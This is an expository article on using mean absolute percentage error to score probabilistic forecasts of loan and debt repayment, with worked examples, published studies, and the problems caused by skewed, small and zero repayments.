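# Mean absolute percentage error as a score for probabilistic forecasts of loan repayment

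## What a probabilistic repayment forecast is

A repayment forecast estimates how much a borrower, or a group of borrowers, will pay back over a stated period. Banks make such forecasts for the loans they have granted. Debt buyers, which purchase overdue loans at a discount and keep what they collect, make them for loans they own or are considering. The forecast can be a single number, such as £700 over the next year. A probabilistic forecast is a set of possible amounts with a probability attached to each.

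Lenders then need a way to tell good forecasts from bad ones. A common procedure reduces each probabilistic forecast to its mean and scores that mean by the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), the average size of the gap between forecast and actual repayment as a percentage of the actual. How well this works depends on how the lender will use the forecast and on the unusual distribution of repayment data.

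### Who forecasts repayment, and for what

The smallest quantity anyone forecasts is one month's repayment on one account, meaning one borrower's debt. Adding up the months gives the account's total over a horizon. Adding up accounts gives the total for a cohort (the debts a lender opened or bought in the same period) or a portfolio (all the debts it holds).

A debt buyer uses these totals to price its next purchase. *Efficient forecasting and uncertainty quantification for large scale account level Monte Carlo* (Baynes, Cotter and colleagues, 2022) describes the practice at Arrow Global, the leading purchaser of overdue consumer debt in the UK. The company uses its forecasts in financial reports and to decide which debts to buy and when to take a borrower to court. It produces new forecasts twice a year, typically looking at least seven years ahead. It also needs a cash value for every account,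 partly because auditors ask for one.

The American debt buyer PRA Group (2026) collected $2.1 billion in 2025 and estimated that it would collect another $8.6 billion from the debts it already held. Errors in such estimates directly affect reported revenue. In the third quarter of 2025, PRA Group (2025) booked $27.4 million of revenue because collections exceeded its forecast, although $15.0 million of that came from a one-off contract adjustment. It booked another $24.0 million because it raised its forecast of future collections. Total portfolio revenue for the quarter was $309.9 million.

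Banks forecast repayment mainly to decide how much to hold in reserve. Under IFRS 9, the international accounting standard for financial instruments, a lender sets aside provisions for expected credit losses. *Comparing two approaches for modelling the loss given default of credit cards* (Botha, Crewe and colleagues, 2026) describes this amount as a probability-weighted sum of cash shortfalls. Such a sum is a mean, so the rules require lenders to provision for the mean loss. Banks also hold capital against unexpected losses, as *An extendable, integrated, and dynamic approach to forecasting and stress-testing credit risk* (Muller, Botha and Beyers, 2026) explains. For that, a bank needs to know how large its losses could be in bad outcomes, as well as the mean. To plan its cash, it also needs to know when repayments will arrive. *The devil is in the details* (Djeundje, Crook and Andreeva,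 2025) predicts cash flows and profit margins over the whole life of 30-year American mortgages.

### The statistical terms, with one invented borrower

A probabilistic repayment forecast is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible repayment. For example, a borrower might have a 0.6 probability of repaying £1,000, a 0.2 probability of repaying £500 and a 0.2 probability of repaying £50. Real forecasts have many more possible amounts. The model in *Dynamic Valuation of Delinquent Credit Card Accounts*, for instance, estimates the probability of collecting any given share of a card debt over any given horizon.

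The mean of a distribution is the average of the possible repayments, each weighted by its probability. For the three-outcome borrower it is

0.6 × £1,000 + 0.2 × £500 + 0.2 × £50 = £600 + £100 + £10 = £710.

The median is the amount that the repayment has at least a 50% chance of being at or below, and at least a 50% chance of being at or above. The probabilities, added up from the smallest amount, total 0.2 at £50 and 0.4 at £500, then pass 0.5 at £1,000, so the median is £1,000. Quantiles extend this idea to other probabilities. For example, the 10% quantile is the smallest amount that the repayment has at least a 10% chance of being at or below.

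A point forecast is a single number taken from the predictive distribution, such as its mean or median. For this borrower the mean is £710 and the median is £1,000. Both are legitimate point forecasts, and the choice between them depends on the forecast's purpose. A company that owns 10,000 such debts should plan on the mean, because it will collect about £7.1 million in total, even though no individual borrower pays £710. A collector who wants the amount that this one borrower will more likely than not pay should use the median.

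A scoring function turns a point forecast and the actual outcome into a penalty, where lower is better. One example is the squared difference between the two. Another is the absolute difference divided by the actual outcome, which analysts average to get MAPE. The expected score is the average penalty a forecast would receive if outcomes followed a given distribution, so analysts can calculate it before any repayments arrive. In a backtest, the analyst makes a forecast using only the information available on a past date, then scores it against what borrowers actually repaid.

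### The shape of repayment data

Individual repayments are far from normally distributed. Thomas, Matuszyk and Moore (2017), in *Collections policy comparison in LGD modelling*, compared two sets of defaulted UK consumer debts over the first 24 months of collection. The lender collected one set itself, and banks had sold the other to a debt buyer.

| | Collected by the lender | Sold to a debt buyer |
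|---|---|---|
| Loans | 11,000 | 70,000 |
| Average debt | £3,609 | £562 |
| Borrowers who repaid everything | 30% | 0.7% |
| Borrowers who repaid part | 60% | 16.3% |
| Borrowers who repaid nothing | 10% | 83% |
| Mean share of the debt repaid | 45.6% | 5% |

Among the sold debts, the mean share repaid is 5% and the median is zero, since more than half of the borrowers paid nothing. A long, thin tail of larger repayments pulls the mean up. The three-outcome borrower has the opposite skew, because a small chance of a very low repayment pulls the mean below the median. Both patterns occur in practice, and which one a lender sees depends heavily on how many collectors have already tried to collect the debt.

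These debts date from the 1990s and early 2000s, but recent data have similar peaks. Botha and colleagues studied credit cards at a large South African bank up to December 2025. Among the defaults that had reached an outcome, the bank had written off about 60%, with a mean loss of 94.2% of the balance. The other borrowers had "cured", meaning that they recovered from default. The study assigns every cured account a loss of exactly zero, so the peak at zero is partly a convention. The overall mean loss, 55.9%, falls in the gap between the two peaks.

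The gap between the peaks causes a practical problem for forecasters. Botha and colleagues first multiplied each account's probability of write-off by its predicted loss if written off. This product is a mean, and it reproduced the cluster of zero losses poorly. They then turned the probability into a yes or a no, so that the predicted loss was either zero or the full loss predicted for a write-off. The altered forecasts resembled the real distribution much more closely, but their averages over time missed the actual loss rate by slightly more, 3.34 percentage points instead of 3.

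Repayment also has limits at both ends. A borrower rarely pays more than the debt plus interest and charges, so repayments cluster at the full amount. Gross payments cannot fall below zero, but net payments can once the lender subtracts the cost of collecting. Thomas and colleagues found some debtors whose loss exceeded 100% for this reason.

Many repayment histories are also unfinished. *The loss optimisation of loan recovery decision times using forecast cash flows* (Botha, Beyers and de Villiers, 2020) uses data on 61,648 South African mortgages with 20-year terms. The oldest began in April 2004 and the records stop in December 2017, so none of the loans could have reached the end of its term. Statisticians call such histories right-censored. The payments after the cut-off are unknown, not necessarily zero.

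Repayment is hard to predict for any one person. For borrowers who repaid part of their debt, Thomas and colleagues' best models explained 23% of the variation in losses among the debts the lender collected and 15% among the sold ones. Most of the predictions were close to the mean. With that much uncertainty, a single number per account leaves out most of what the lender knows and doesn't know about repayment, which is the main argument for forecasting a distribution.

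### A debt buyer's model, step by step

Arrow Global's commercial model is confidential, so Baynes and colleagues published a simpler model with the same main features. The published model follows each account for seven years in 84 monthly steps. *Modelling Repayment Patterns in the Collections Process for Unsecured Consumer Debt* (Thomas, 2015) takes a similar approach, estimating recoveries on UK loans with Markov chains, in which each month's state depends only on the previous month's.

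Each month begins with the probability p that the borrower pays anything. The model obtains it from a logistic regression, a formula that adds up several influences and converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × credit score + 2 × (1 if the borrower paid last month, otherwise 0)

The constants a and b depend on the account's "segment", which stands for the collection strategy in use, such as calls from an agent or preparation for court. In segment 1, a is −1 and b is 0.1; in segment 2, they are 0 and 0.4; and in segment 3, they are −4 and 0.2. For someone in segment 1 with a credit score of 1 who missed last month's payment, the sum is −0.9, which converts to a 29% chance of paying. If the same person had paid last month, the sum would be 1.1 and the chance 75%.

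The computer then draws a random number to decide whether the borrower pays. A payment is £50 or the remaining balance, whichever is smaller. The model subtracts any payment from the balance and applies the formula again for the next month, using the updated balance and payment record. Someone who owes £500 clears the debt in ten payments, and nobody can pay more than 84 × £50 = £4,200, however large the debt. At six set dates, the model also moves ten eligible accounts from segment 3 to segment 1, choosing the ones with the best credit scores among those that did not pay the month before. This imitates a firm with limited staff deciding whom to pursue, and it means one borrower's payments can affect another's.

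One pass through the 84 months gives one possible total for the account. Repeating the pass many times with new random numbers gives many possible totals. Their relative frequencies approximate the predictive distribution, and their average estimates its mean.

These rules produce the features of real data without anyone adding them by hand. In the simulated population, 60% of accounts start in segment 3, and 60% of credit scores cluster tightly around −5. A borrower with both characteristics who did not pay last month has a monthly payment probability of about 0.7%. If the account stays in segment 3, the chance of no payment in any of the 84 months is 0.9933^84, or roughly 57%. This borrower's distribution therefore has more than half of its probability at exactly zero and a thin tail above it.

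Simulation takes computing time, and Arrow Global has millions of accounts, so Baynes and colleagues gave more passes to the accounts whose totals vary most. In a test with 1,000 accounts, the median number of passes was 78 in segment 1 and 9 for accounts in segment 3 that could not change segment. Nine passes are enough when the goal is a portfolio total, but they give only a crude picture of a single account's distribution.

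For the portfolio total, the researchers judged that a full distribution would take too much computation, so they reported a mean with a 95% prediction interval, a range meant to contain the actual total 95 times in 100. With equal numbers of passes, the interval's width was 12.4% of its midpoint for 100 accounts and 3.4% for 1,000. The intervals contained the outcome about as often as they should. However, these outcomes came from the same model as the forecasts, so the check supports the method of building intervals but does not test how closely real borrowers follow the model.

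### Two models from 2026

Muller and colleagues classify each loan every month as up to date, in arrears, settled or written off. A borrower who remains in arrears from one month to the next pays either that month's whole instalment or nothing, as decided by a random draw. The probability of payment is 40% a month, or 20% for a loan heading for write-off. The researchers chose these values by judgement and simulated all of their loans, so the figures are illustrative, not measured. For the South African mortgages, Botha and colleagues had earlier estimated payment probabilities from actual records: 87% a month across all accounts, 81% for those that had ever been in arrears or written off, and 45% for those that the bank wrote off. These figures are higher because they include the months before borrowers fell behind.

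*CADENCE* (Wu and Huang, 2026) describes a model developed at the business lender Slope that focuses on when money will move. The model covers all the recurring cash flows of small businesses, from customer payments to payroll, and loan repayments are only one kind. From a business's past transactions with one counterparty, it gives the probability that the next payment will come on each of the next 200 days, and the probability that no payment will come in that time. It forecasts the amount as a single number. Wu and Huang trained that part of the model on squared errors in the logarithm of the amount, which are smallest on average when the forecast is the geometric mean. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary mean whenever the amount is uncertain.

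Wu and Huang's backtest gives each held-back customer a reference date, shows the model only transactions up to that date, and takes the first transaction afterwards as the outcome. After they updated the forecasts for the days that had already passed without a transaction, the predicted probability of any payment differed from the observed frequency by about 0.05 on average. A lender could turn this output into a repayment forecast for, say, the next month. If at most one payment can fall in that month, the forecast distribution has only two possible values, zero and the estimated amount.

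## Computing MAPE from the mean of the distribution

For n probabilistic forecasts with means m₁ to mₙ and actual repayments y₁ to yₙ, the formula for MAPE is

MAPE = (1/n) × Σ |mᵢ − yᵢ| / yᵢ

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take the mean of each predictive distribution.
2. Subtract the actual repayment and ignore the sign of the result.
3. Divide by the actual repayment. This gives the absolute percentage error (APE) of one forecast.
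4. Average the APEs over all the forecasts.

For the three-outcome borrower, the mean is £710, and the APE depends on which outcome occurs.

| Actual repayment | Probability | Error | APE | Probability × APE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 0.6 | £290 | 29% | 17.4% |
| £500 | 0.2 | £210 | 42% | 8.4% |
| £50 | 0.2 | £660 | 1,320% | 264.0% |

The last column adds up to an expected APE of 289.8%. A lender with ten such borrowers, of whom six repaid £1,000, two repaid £500 and two repaid £50, would compute the same figure as its MAPE. The score is this high even though the forecast of £710 is the exact mean of the true distribution. Most of it comes from the £50 outcome, where the formula divides a large error by a small repayment.

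The score depends heavily on the divisor. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) lists the APE next to the "relative error", which divides by the forecast instead of the actual. Dividing by the forecast of £710 would give the same borrower an expected score of 49%, about a sixth of the expected APE. The APE is also undefined when a borrower repays nothing, because the formula divides by zero.

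### Getting the mean out of a model

Models produce their predictive distributions in different forms, so the first step varies.

With a simulation, the mean is the average of the simulated repayments. Baynes and colleagues calculate it for each account and month, then add up the results. The mean of a total is always the sum of the individual means, even when one borrower's payments affect another's. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* (2016) applies the same rule to pools of 1,000 mortgages, summing the expectations of the individual loans to get the expected prepayment rate (the rate of early repayment). The rule does not hold for medians, which for 10,000 three-outcome borrowers add up to £10 million instead of £7.1 million.

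An average of a few draws can be far from the mean. The three-outcome distribution has a standard deviation of £383, so an average of nine draws would typically miss the true mean of £710 by about £128, and an average of 100 draws by about £38. Such errors matter little for a portfolio total, but they can change the score of a single account. The expected APE would be 338% for an estimate £128 too high and 241% for one £128 too low.

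Other models estimate the probability that a borrower pays and, separately, the amount. The mean is then

probability of paying × mean amount among those who pay.

A borrower who has a 29% chance of paying £50 this month, and otherwise pays nothing, has a mean payment of 0.29 × £50 = £14.50. When payment amounts vary, the probability of paying must be multiplied by the mean amount among payers only, since an average over all borrowers would count the non-payers twice.

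Any error in the probability carries over to the mean. Sancarlos, Bahilo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a data-driven debt collection strategy*, give the example of a model that predicts a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.01, which would make the expected payment 100 times too small. Their own model, built from 156,166 records of a debt collection company, estimates the probability that a debtor pays within the next seven days. They chose among versions of it mainly by calibration, which is how closely the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. To measure this, they sorted debtors by predicted probability and looked for the range in which the predicted and actual numbers of payers differed most. In their first test, the largest gap was 0.34% of all debtors for the best version and 0.59% for the version without calibration adjustment.

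The same weighting works when the model has several cases with positive payments. *Bayesian Forecasting of Prepayment Rates for Individual Pools of Mortgages* (Popova, Popova and George, 2008) describes a model of 74 American mortgage pools in which prepayment is either "average" or "high", each with its own probability. To calculate the error of each forecast, the researchers used the mean, which is the probability-weighted average of the two levels. The mean lies between the two levels that are likely under the model.

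Some models produce a list of quantiles instead. The mean of a distribution equals the average of all its quantiles from 0% to 100%, so an analyst can approximate the mean by dividing the probability scale into equal slices and averaging the quantiles at their midpoints. With five slices, the three-outcome borrower's quantiles at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% are £50, £500, £1,000, £1,000 and £1,000, which average £710, the exact mean. The nine quantiles at 10%, 20%, ..., 90% average £678, because five of the nine are £1,000, which gives that outcome a weight of five ninths instead of 0.6.

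The choice of quantile grid matters more when the distribution has a long upper tail. For the sold debts that Thomas and colleagues studied, every quantile up to 83% is zero. With a grid that stopped at 80%, the computed mean share repaid would be zero instead of 5%.

### The trap in models of log repayment

Many amounts of money have a long upper tail, so forecasters often model their logarithms, which are more symmetric. If the logarithm of a repayment follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the repayment follows a lognormal distribution. Converting μ back to pounds with exp(μ) gives the median repayment rather than the mean, because taking exponentials keeps the outcomes in the same order, so half of them still lie below exp(μ).

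The mean is higher. For example, if a borrower is equally likely to repay £100 or £10,000, the average of the two logarithms is the logarithm of £1,000, but the average repayment is £5,050. For a lognormal distribution, the exact result is

mean = exp(μ + σ²/2).

If x is normal with mean μ and variance σ², the mean of eˣ is the integral of eˣ times the density of x. Completing the square in the exponent turns this product into exp(μ + σ²/2) times a normal density with mean μ + σ². That density integrates to 1, so the mean of eˣ is exp(μ + σ²/2).

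The ratio of the mean to the median depends only on σ. The mean is 5% above the median when σ is 0.3, 13% above it when σ is 0.5, and 65% above it when σ is 1. With μ = 6 and σ = 1, the median is £403 and the mean is £665. The payment amounts that Wu and Huang forecast are geometric means, so they also underestimate the mean. If the errors in the logarithm are roughly normal, a lender can correct this by estimating σ² from past errors and multiplying the forecast amount by exp(σ²/2).

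Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give an example from the Chinese payments and lending company Ant Financial in *Large-scale Uncertainty Estimation and Its Application in Revenue Forecast of SMEs*. They forecast the revenue of small and medium-sized firms over the next six months, and the company uses these forecasts in setting credit limits. Their method, SN-GBM, fits two sets of decision trees, one for μ and one for the logarithm of σ, to the logarithm of revenue. They trained it on 10 million samples from the twelve months of 2018, with 215 features for each firm, and tested it on data from January to May 2019.

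Zhang and colleagues describe their main score as the MAPE of the forecast expectation, but their formula uses exp(μ), the median. Elsewhere, they use the correct mean, exp(μ + σ²/2), to calculate relative uncertainty. SN-GBM's MAPE ranged from 0.276 to 0.301 over the five test months. The MAPE of XGBoost, a widely used method that gives only a point forecast, ranged from 0.277 to 0.314. SN-GBM's MAPE was lower in four of the five months, by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points.

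The difference between mean and median could affect the comparison between SN-GBM and XGBoost. If every firm's revenue were lognormal with σ = 0.34, forecasting the median would give an expected APE of about 28%, close to the published scores. Forecasting the mean, which is 6% higher than the median, would give about 30%. This two-point gap is larger than three of SN-GBM's four winning margins. If XGBoost was forecasting mean revenue, some of SN-GBM's advantage may come from forecasting lower revenue for each firm. The study still supports the claim that the two methods are about equally accurate.

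### What the mean leaves out

Suppose one forecaster gives the three-outcome distribution and another states with certainty that the borrower will repay £710. Both forecasts have a mean of £710, so they get the same APE whatever the borrower does, even though the second forecaster gave zero probability to every outcome that can occur.

In Ant Financial's data, the discarded information was useful. When Zhang and colleagues sorted firms by predicted σ, more than 90% of the forecasts in the half with lower σ were within 30% of actual revenue. They suggested using those forecasts directly when setting credit limits and multiplying the others by an adjustment factor. They also added three features measuring how much a firm's revenue had varied over the past 3, 6 and 12 months. These features improved the forecast distributions significantly but hardly improved the point forecasts, so a lender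 that looked only at MAPE would have had little reason to keep them.

Aktekin, Soyer and Xu (2013), in *Assessment of Mortgage Default Risk via Bayesian State Space Models*, reported MAPE together with two measures of the forecast's spread. They forecast the monthly number of defaults among a group of Atlanta-area mortgages dating from 1994. Defaults differ from repayments, but the scoring method is the same. For each month, they calculated the APE of the predictive distribution's mean. They also computed a 95% interval and checked whether it contained the actual count. Their models used house prices, interest rates, unemployment and the burden of mortgage payments as economic variables. Their results for months 35 to 44 of the data included the following.

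| Model | MAPE | Months inside the 95% interval | Average width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No economic variables | 13.6% | 10 of 10 | 121 defaults |
| Economic variables | 17.1% | 4 of 10 | 11.4 defaults |
| Economic variables and seasonal effects | 13.4% | 5 of 10 | 37.4 defaults |

The first and third models have almost the same MAPE, but the first model's intervals were more than three times as wide, and the third model's 95% intervals missed the actual value in five of the ten months. A bank that set its reserves by the third model's upper limit would have had too little in reserve far more often than it expected. Ten months are too few to estimate coverage precisely, but five misses would be very unlikely if the intervals had 95% coverage.

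The same study also has an example of MAPE rising while the absolute error fell. Between months 35–44 and months 135–144, the first model's root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) fell from 21.9 defaults to 2.8. Its MAPE rose from 13.6% to 36.9% because there were far fewer defaults in the later months, so the errors were larger relative to the total.

An analyst who has simulated draws might try to keep the spread by calculating the APE of every draw and averaging the results. This is a different score, and it is never smaller than the APE of the mean. For draws x₁ to x_K with mean m,

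|m − y| / y ≤ (1/K) × Σ |xₖ − y| / y.

The reason is that draws above and below the actual repayment partly cancel when the analyst averages them first, but cannot cancel once the signs are gone. The two sides are equal only if no two draws lie on opposite sides of the actual. If the three-outcome borrower repays £500, the APE of the mean is 42%, while the average APE over the draws is

0.6 × 100% + 0.2 × 0% + 0.2 × 90% = 78%.

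The two scores agree if the borrower repays £1,000 or £50, because those are the highest and lowest possible repayments. Overall, the expected score rises from 290% to 297%, so analysts need to state which calculation they used.

Averaging over draws also gives forecasters an incentive to overstate their certainty. A forecaster who claims to be certain of £710 would have an expected score of 290%, while one who gives the true distribution would have a worse score of 297%. The continuous ranked probability score removes this incentive by subtracting a term for the forecast's own spread.

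### Why MAPE is popular

MAPE has no units, so a lender can compare errors across small personal loans and large mortgages, or across debts in pounds and euros. It is also easy to explain. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) attributes its frequent use to its "very intuitive interpretation in terms of relative error", and adds that customers sometimes respond more to relative than to absolute changes in price.

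Gneiting compiled four surveys of how businesses and organisations evaluated their forecasts. The share that used the absolute percentage error was 9% in a survey published in 1982, 52% in 1995, 45% in 2006 and 44% in 2007. The share that used the squared error fell from 27% in the first survey to 9% in the last. These figures are old and each survey had different respondents, so they are only a rough guide to the trend. Gneiting suggested that the percentage error was popular because businesses mostly forecast demand, sales and costs, which cannot be negative. The squared error was more common in academic work. Of the 32 articles in the 2008 volume of the *International Journal of Forecasting* that compared forecasts by an average score, 21 used the squared error and 8 the absolute percentage error.

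More recent papers still use MAPE, though they say little about how common it is in business. *Large Language Models for Forecasting and Anomaly Detection* (2024), a literature review, cites three recent works that used MAPE and eight that used the mean absolute error. It describes MAPE as very easy to interpret but says it can mislead for values close to zero. *Financial Management System for SMEs* (2025) uses MAPE to compare forecasts of small firms' cash flow. With one month of past data, a purpose-built method scored 11.85% and the standard forecasting tool Prophet scored 159.40%. With nine months, they scored 13.06% and 14.29%.

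Another attraction of MAPE is that it seems to have an absolute meaning, but for individual repayments, a fixed scale of accuracy mostly measures how variable the borrowers are. *Analyzing the ecological relations of technology innovation of the Chinese high-tech industry* reproduces a scale that Lewis published in 1982, on which a MAPE below 10% is "highly accurate", 10–20% is "good", 20–50% is "reasonable" and above 50% is "inaccurate". By this scale, the £710 forecast for the three-outcome borrower is very inaccurate, even though the forecaster knew the exact probability of every outcome.

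### Has anyone used MAPE to score repayment forecasts?

Few published studies appear to score repayment forecasts by MAPE. Researchers have usually chosen measures closer to their purpose. Sancarlos and colleagues used calibration and the logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident errors about whether a debtor will pay. Baynes and colleagues checked how often their intervals contained the simulated portfolio total. Popova, Popova and George compared two versions of their prepayment model using Bayes factors, which measure how much more probable the data are under one model than under another. Wu and Huang measured how often their model predicted the next payment date to within a day, and how useful its forecasts were in lending decisions. At the same loss rate, a lender using their model could approve 18.2% more applications than one using a baseline that looks for regular cycles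 in past payments.

The closest case comes from Ant Group, formerly Ant Financial. When customers miss a bill, the company tries to deduct the money from their linked bank accounts, usually without knowing how much is in them. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Deduction Path Learning via Reinforcement Learning with Environmental Correction*, built a model that predicts the available balance from a customer's past spending. They trained it on 134,032 cases with real balances from several banks and reported a MAPE of 0.12 on another 64,124.

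This result is weak evidence about MAPE as a score for probabilistic repayment forecasts. The model predicts the balance, which limits what the company can collect but is not a repayment, and it gives a single number instead of a distribution. The formula in the paper also lacks the absolute value signs. If Xiao and colleagues calculated the score as printed, overestimates and underestimates would cancel, and 0.12 would be the average bias. When they used the predictions to train the system that decides how much to deduct, they multiplied each predicted balance by 1.6, the factor that let the system collect the largest share of the bills in their tests.

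## Small and zero repayments

MAPE divides each error by the actual repayment, so the same error in pounds counts for more when the repayment is small. A £100 error has an APE of 10% if the borrower repaid £1,000 and 200% if the borrower repaid £50. The error on the £50 repayment adds 20 times as much to the MAPE, although it costs the lender the same amount.

This is why the £50 outcome accounts for 264 of the 290 percentage points in the three-outcome borrower's expected APE. If the low repayment were £5 instead of £50, the mean repayment would fall only from £710 to £701, but the expected APE would rise to about 2,800%. At £1, the expected APE would be about 14,000%. The mean repayment is almost the same in all three cases, so a debt buyer would pay about the same for each account.

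One account can have a similar effect on a whole portfolio. Suppose a lender's forecasts are 10% out on 999 accounts, and the last borrower repays £1 against a forecast of £500. The MAPE is about 60%, but would be 10% without the last borrower. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, illustrate this with two series that differ in a single unusually low value. The forecasts are the same, but the series with the low value has a higher MAPE. They also point out that a forecast can be very close to a tiny actual value and still have a huge percentage error. For example, forecasting £2 for a 10p repayment gives an APE of 1,900%, the same as forecasting £1,000 for a £50 repayment.

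Small amounts are also harder to predict in percentage terms, whatever the score. *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts* (Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues, 2022) studied shop sales that follow a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. It divided the average error by average sales, which avoids tiny divisors. By that measure, an error of about 70% is excellent for a product that sells one unit a day, while 20% is disappointing for one that sells 100. A higher percentage error on small debts therefore doesn't by itself show that a lender's model is worse at forecasting them.

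### Why the average may never settle

Averages normally become more reliable as data accumulate. The average APE may not, because its expected value can be infinite.

Suppose a repayment is equally likely to be any amount between £0 and £1,000, and the forecast is £500. Repayments between 50p and £1 are rare, but their APEs are so large that they add about 35 percentage points to the expected APE. Repayments between 25p and 50p are half as likely but have APEs about twice as large, so they add about another 35 points. Each further halving of the range adds about the same amount, and the range can be halved forever, so the expected APE is infinite.

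The general requirement is that the expected value of one over the repayment must be finite. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* proves an equivalent condition. The probability of a repayment of exactly zero must be zero, and the following sum over k = 1, 2, 3, ... must be finite:

Σ k × P(repayment between 1/(k+1) and 1/k)

A positive forecast has a finite expected absolute percentage error (APE) only if a certain sum is finite. Its terms, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, are k times the probability of a repayment between 1/(k+1) and 1/k. If the probability of a repayment below a small amount ε is ε, the terms are 1/(k+1) and the sum is infinite. If the probability is ε², the terms shrink roughly as 2/k² and the sum is finite. When the sum is infinite, every positive forecast has an infinite expected APE, while a forecast of zero scores 100%, so zero is the best forecast regardless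 of how much the borrower is likely to repay.

Real repayments are in whole pence, so the expected APE over positive repayments is always finite, but it can be impossible to estimate in practice. If the repayment is equally likely to be any whole number of pence from 1p to £1,000, the £500 forecast has an expected APE of 535%. About one borrower in 1,000 repays less than £1, and these borrowers account for 259 of the 535 percentage points. A sample of 1,000 accounts has a 37% chance of containing none of them, in which case its MAPE averages about 277%. With 10,000 accounts, the standard error of the MAPE is still about 200 percentage points, and reducing it to 10 would take about four million accounts. The problem is much milder for a lender whose borrowers all repay either nothing or at least £5.

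Forecasting models can have the same problem. If a model gives repayments a lognormal distribution, very small repayments are rare enough for the expected APE to be finite. But analysts who model the logarithm of an amount often have to estimate its variance too, which gives a "log-T" distribution with fatter tails. *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting* (West, 2020) notes that one over the outcome then has no finite expected value, and suggests truncating the distribution to a finite range. *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting* (Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues, 2021) proposes the same remedy for its forecasts of supermarket spending. After truncation, the expected score depends on the lower limit the analyst chooses. Simulation can hide the problem, since the average APE over any finite number of positive draws is finite.

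### Six ways to handle exact zeros

Exact zeros, which leave the APE undefined, are common in ordinary data. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2006) tested error measures on three real series. Two of them, monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant, contained exact zeros. Only one of the measures gave usable results for all three series. In debt collection, most of the data can be zeros, as it was for the sold debts that Thomas and colleagues studied.

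Changing the three-outcome borrower's £50 repayment to £0 shows the effect of each treatment of zeros. The borrower then repays £1,000 with probability 0.6, £500 with probability 0.2 and nothing with probability 0.2. The mean is £700, which is the right forecast for a debt buyer pricing thousands of such accounts. The table gives the expected scores of four forecasts. A forecast of zero for a zero repayment counts as no error, except under MAAPE, which is undefined in that case.

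| Treatment of zeros | Forecast £0 | Forecast £500 | Forecast £700 | Forecast £1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 100% | 37.5% | 32.5% | 25% |
| Divide by at least £1 | 80% | 10,030% | 14,026% | 20,020% |
| Cap the APE at 100% | 80% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
| MAAPE (in radians) | undefined | 0.592 | 0.565 | 0.471 |
| ZAPE, charging f | 80% | 10,030% | 14,026% | 20,020% |
| ZAPE, charging f/(1 + f) | 80% | 50% | 46% | 40% |

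The true mean does not get the best score in any row.

Removing the borrowers who repay nothing leaves a 0.75 probability of a £1,000 repayment and a 0.25 probability of £500. The best forecast is then £1,000, which scores 25%, against 32.5% for the true mean across all borrowers. The probability of default does not affect the best forecast or its score. If the chance of no repayment were 0.9 and the payers split in the same way, £1,000 would still score 25%, although the mean would be only £87.50. A debt buyer that chose its forecasts by this score would pay far too much.

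Dropping zeros can make sense when a zero is not a real outcome. *STGAtt* (2025), which forecasts traffic, leaves out zero readings because they often mean a closed road or a system error. But a zero repayment is usually a genuine outcome, and the one a lender most wants to predict. Hewamalage and colleagues add that when zeros are left out, the forecast with the lowest expected MAPE is no longer the mean, the median or any other meaningful summary of the full distribution.

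Dividing by the actual repayment, with a floor of £1, has the opposite effect. A forecast of £0 scores 80% and the true mean of £700 scores about 14,000%, because each pound forecast for a borrower who pays nothing adds 100 percentage points to the error. Raising the floor changes the best forecast but never makes it £700. For this borrower, the best forecast is £0 for any floor below £200, £500 for floors between £200 and about £667, and £1,000 for higher ones.

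**Adding one.** Adding £1 to every divisor gives almost the same scores as the £1 floor. Another version adds one to both the forecast and the actual and takes the logarithm of their ratio:

ln((actual + 1) / (forecast + 1))

Hewamalage and colleagues list two forecasting competitions, on Walmart sales and on restaurant visitors, that scored entries by the root mean square of these errors. The best forecast under that score is found by adding one to each outcome, taking the geometric mean, and subtracting one. For the zero version of the borrower it is £218. If the lender records repayments in pence, the formula adds and subtracts one penny instead of one pound, and the best forecast drops to £87. Hewamalage and colleagues describe these measures as giving unbiased forecasts because over-forecasts and under-forecasts balance. They balance as ratios, but a lender that planned on £218 per account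 would collect more than three times as much as it expected.

**Capping.** An analyst can limit each APE to, say, 100%. Every positive forecast then gets the same penalty on a zero repayment, so the other two outcomes determine which positive forecast is best. £1,000 has the lowest expected APE, at 40%. But with any cap above 300%, the penalty on zeros is large enough to make £0 the best forecast.

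*4G 5G Cell-level Multi-indicator Forecasting based on Dense-MLP* (2022) describes a related method for training a model of mobile network traffic. When an APE exceeds 100%, the method divides the error by the average actual in the same row of data instead of the single actual. This limits the influence of small values but makes the penalty jump at the 100% threshold. If the row average is £700 and the actual is £500, a forecast of £1,000 receives a penalty of 100%, while a worse forecast of £1,010 receives only 73%.

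**MAAPE.** Kim and Kim (2016), in *A new metric of absolute percentage error for intermittent demand forecasts*, proposed the mean arctangent absolute percentage error. They pictured a right-angled triangle whose two shorter sides are the actual and the error. The APE is the slope of the long side, and MAAPE averages the angle instead:

arctan(|forecast − actual| / actual)

The slope has no upper limit, but the angle cannot exceed π/2, or about 1.571 radians. For the original three-outcome borrower, this reduces the £50 outcome's share of the mean forecast's score from 91% to 55%. Zeros are still a problem. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that every positive forecast gets the maximum penalty when the actual is zero, so forecasting £1 for someone who repays nothing scores as badly as forecasting £1,000. When the forecast and the actual are both zero, the formula is undefined, so the analyst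 needs an extra rule to score a perfect forecast of non-payment. For the zero version of the borrower, a forecast of £1,000 gets a better MAAPE than the mean, as it also does when zeros are dropped.

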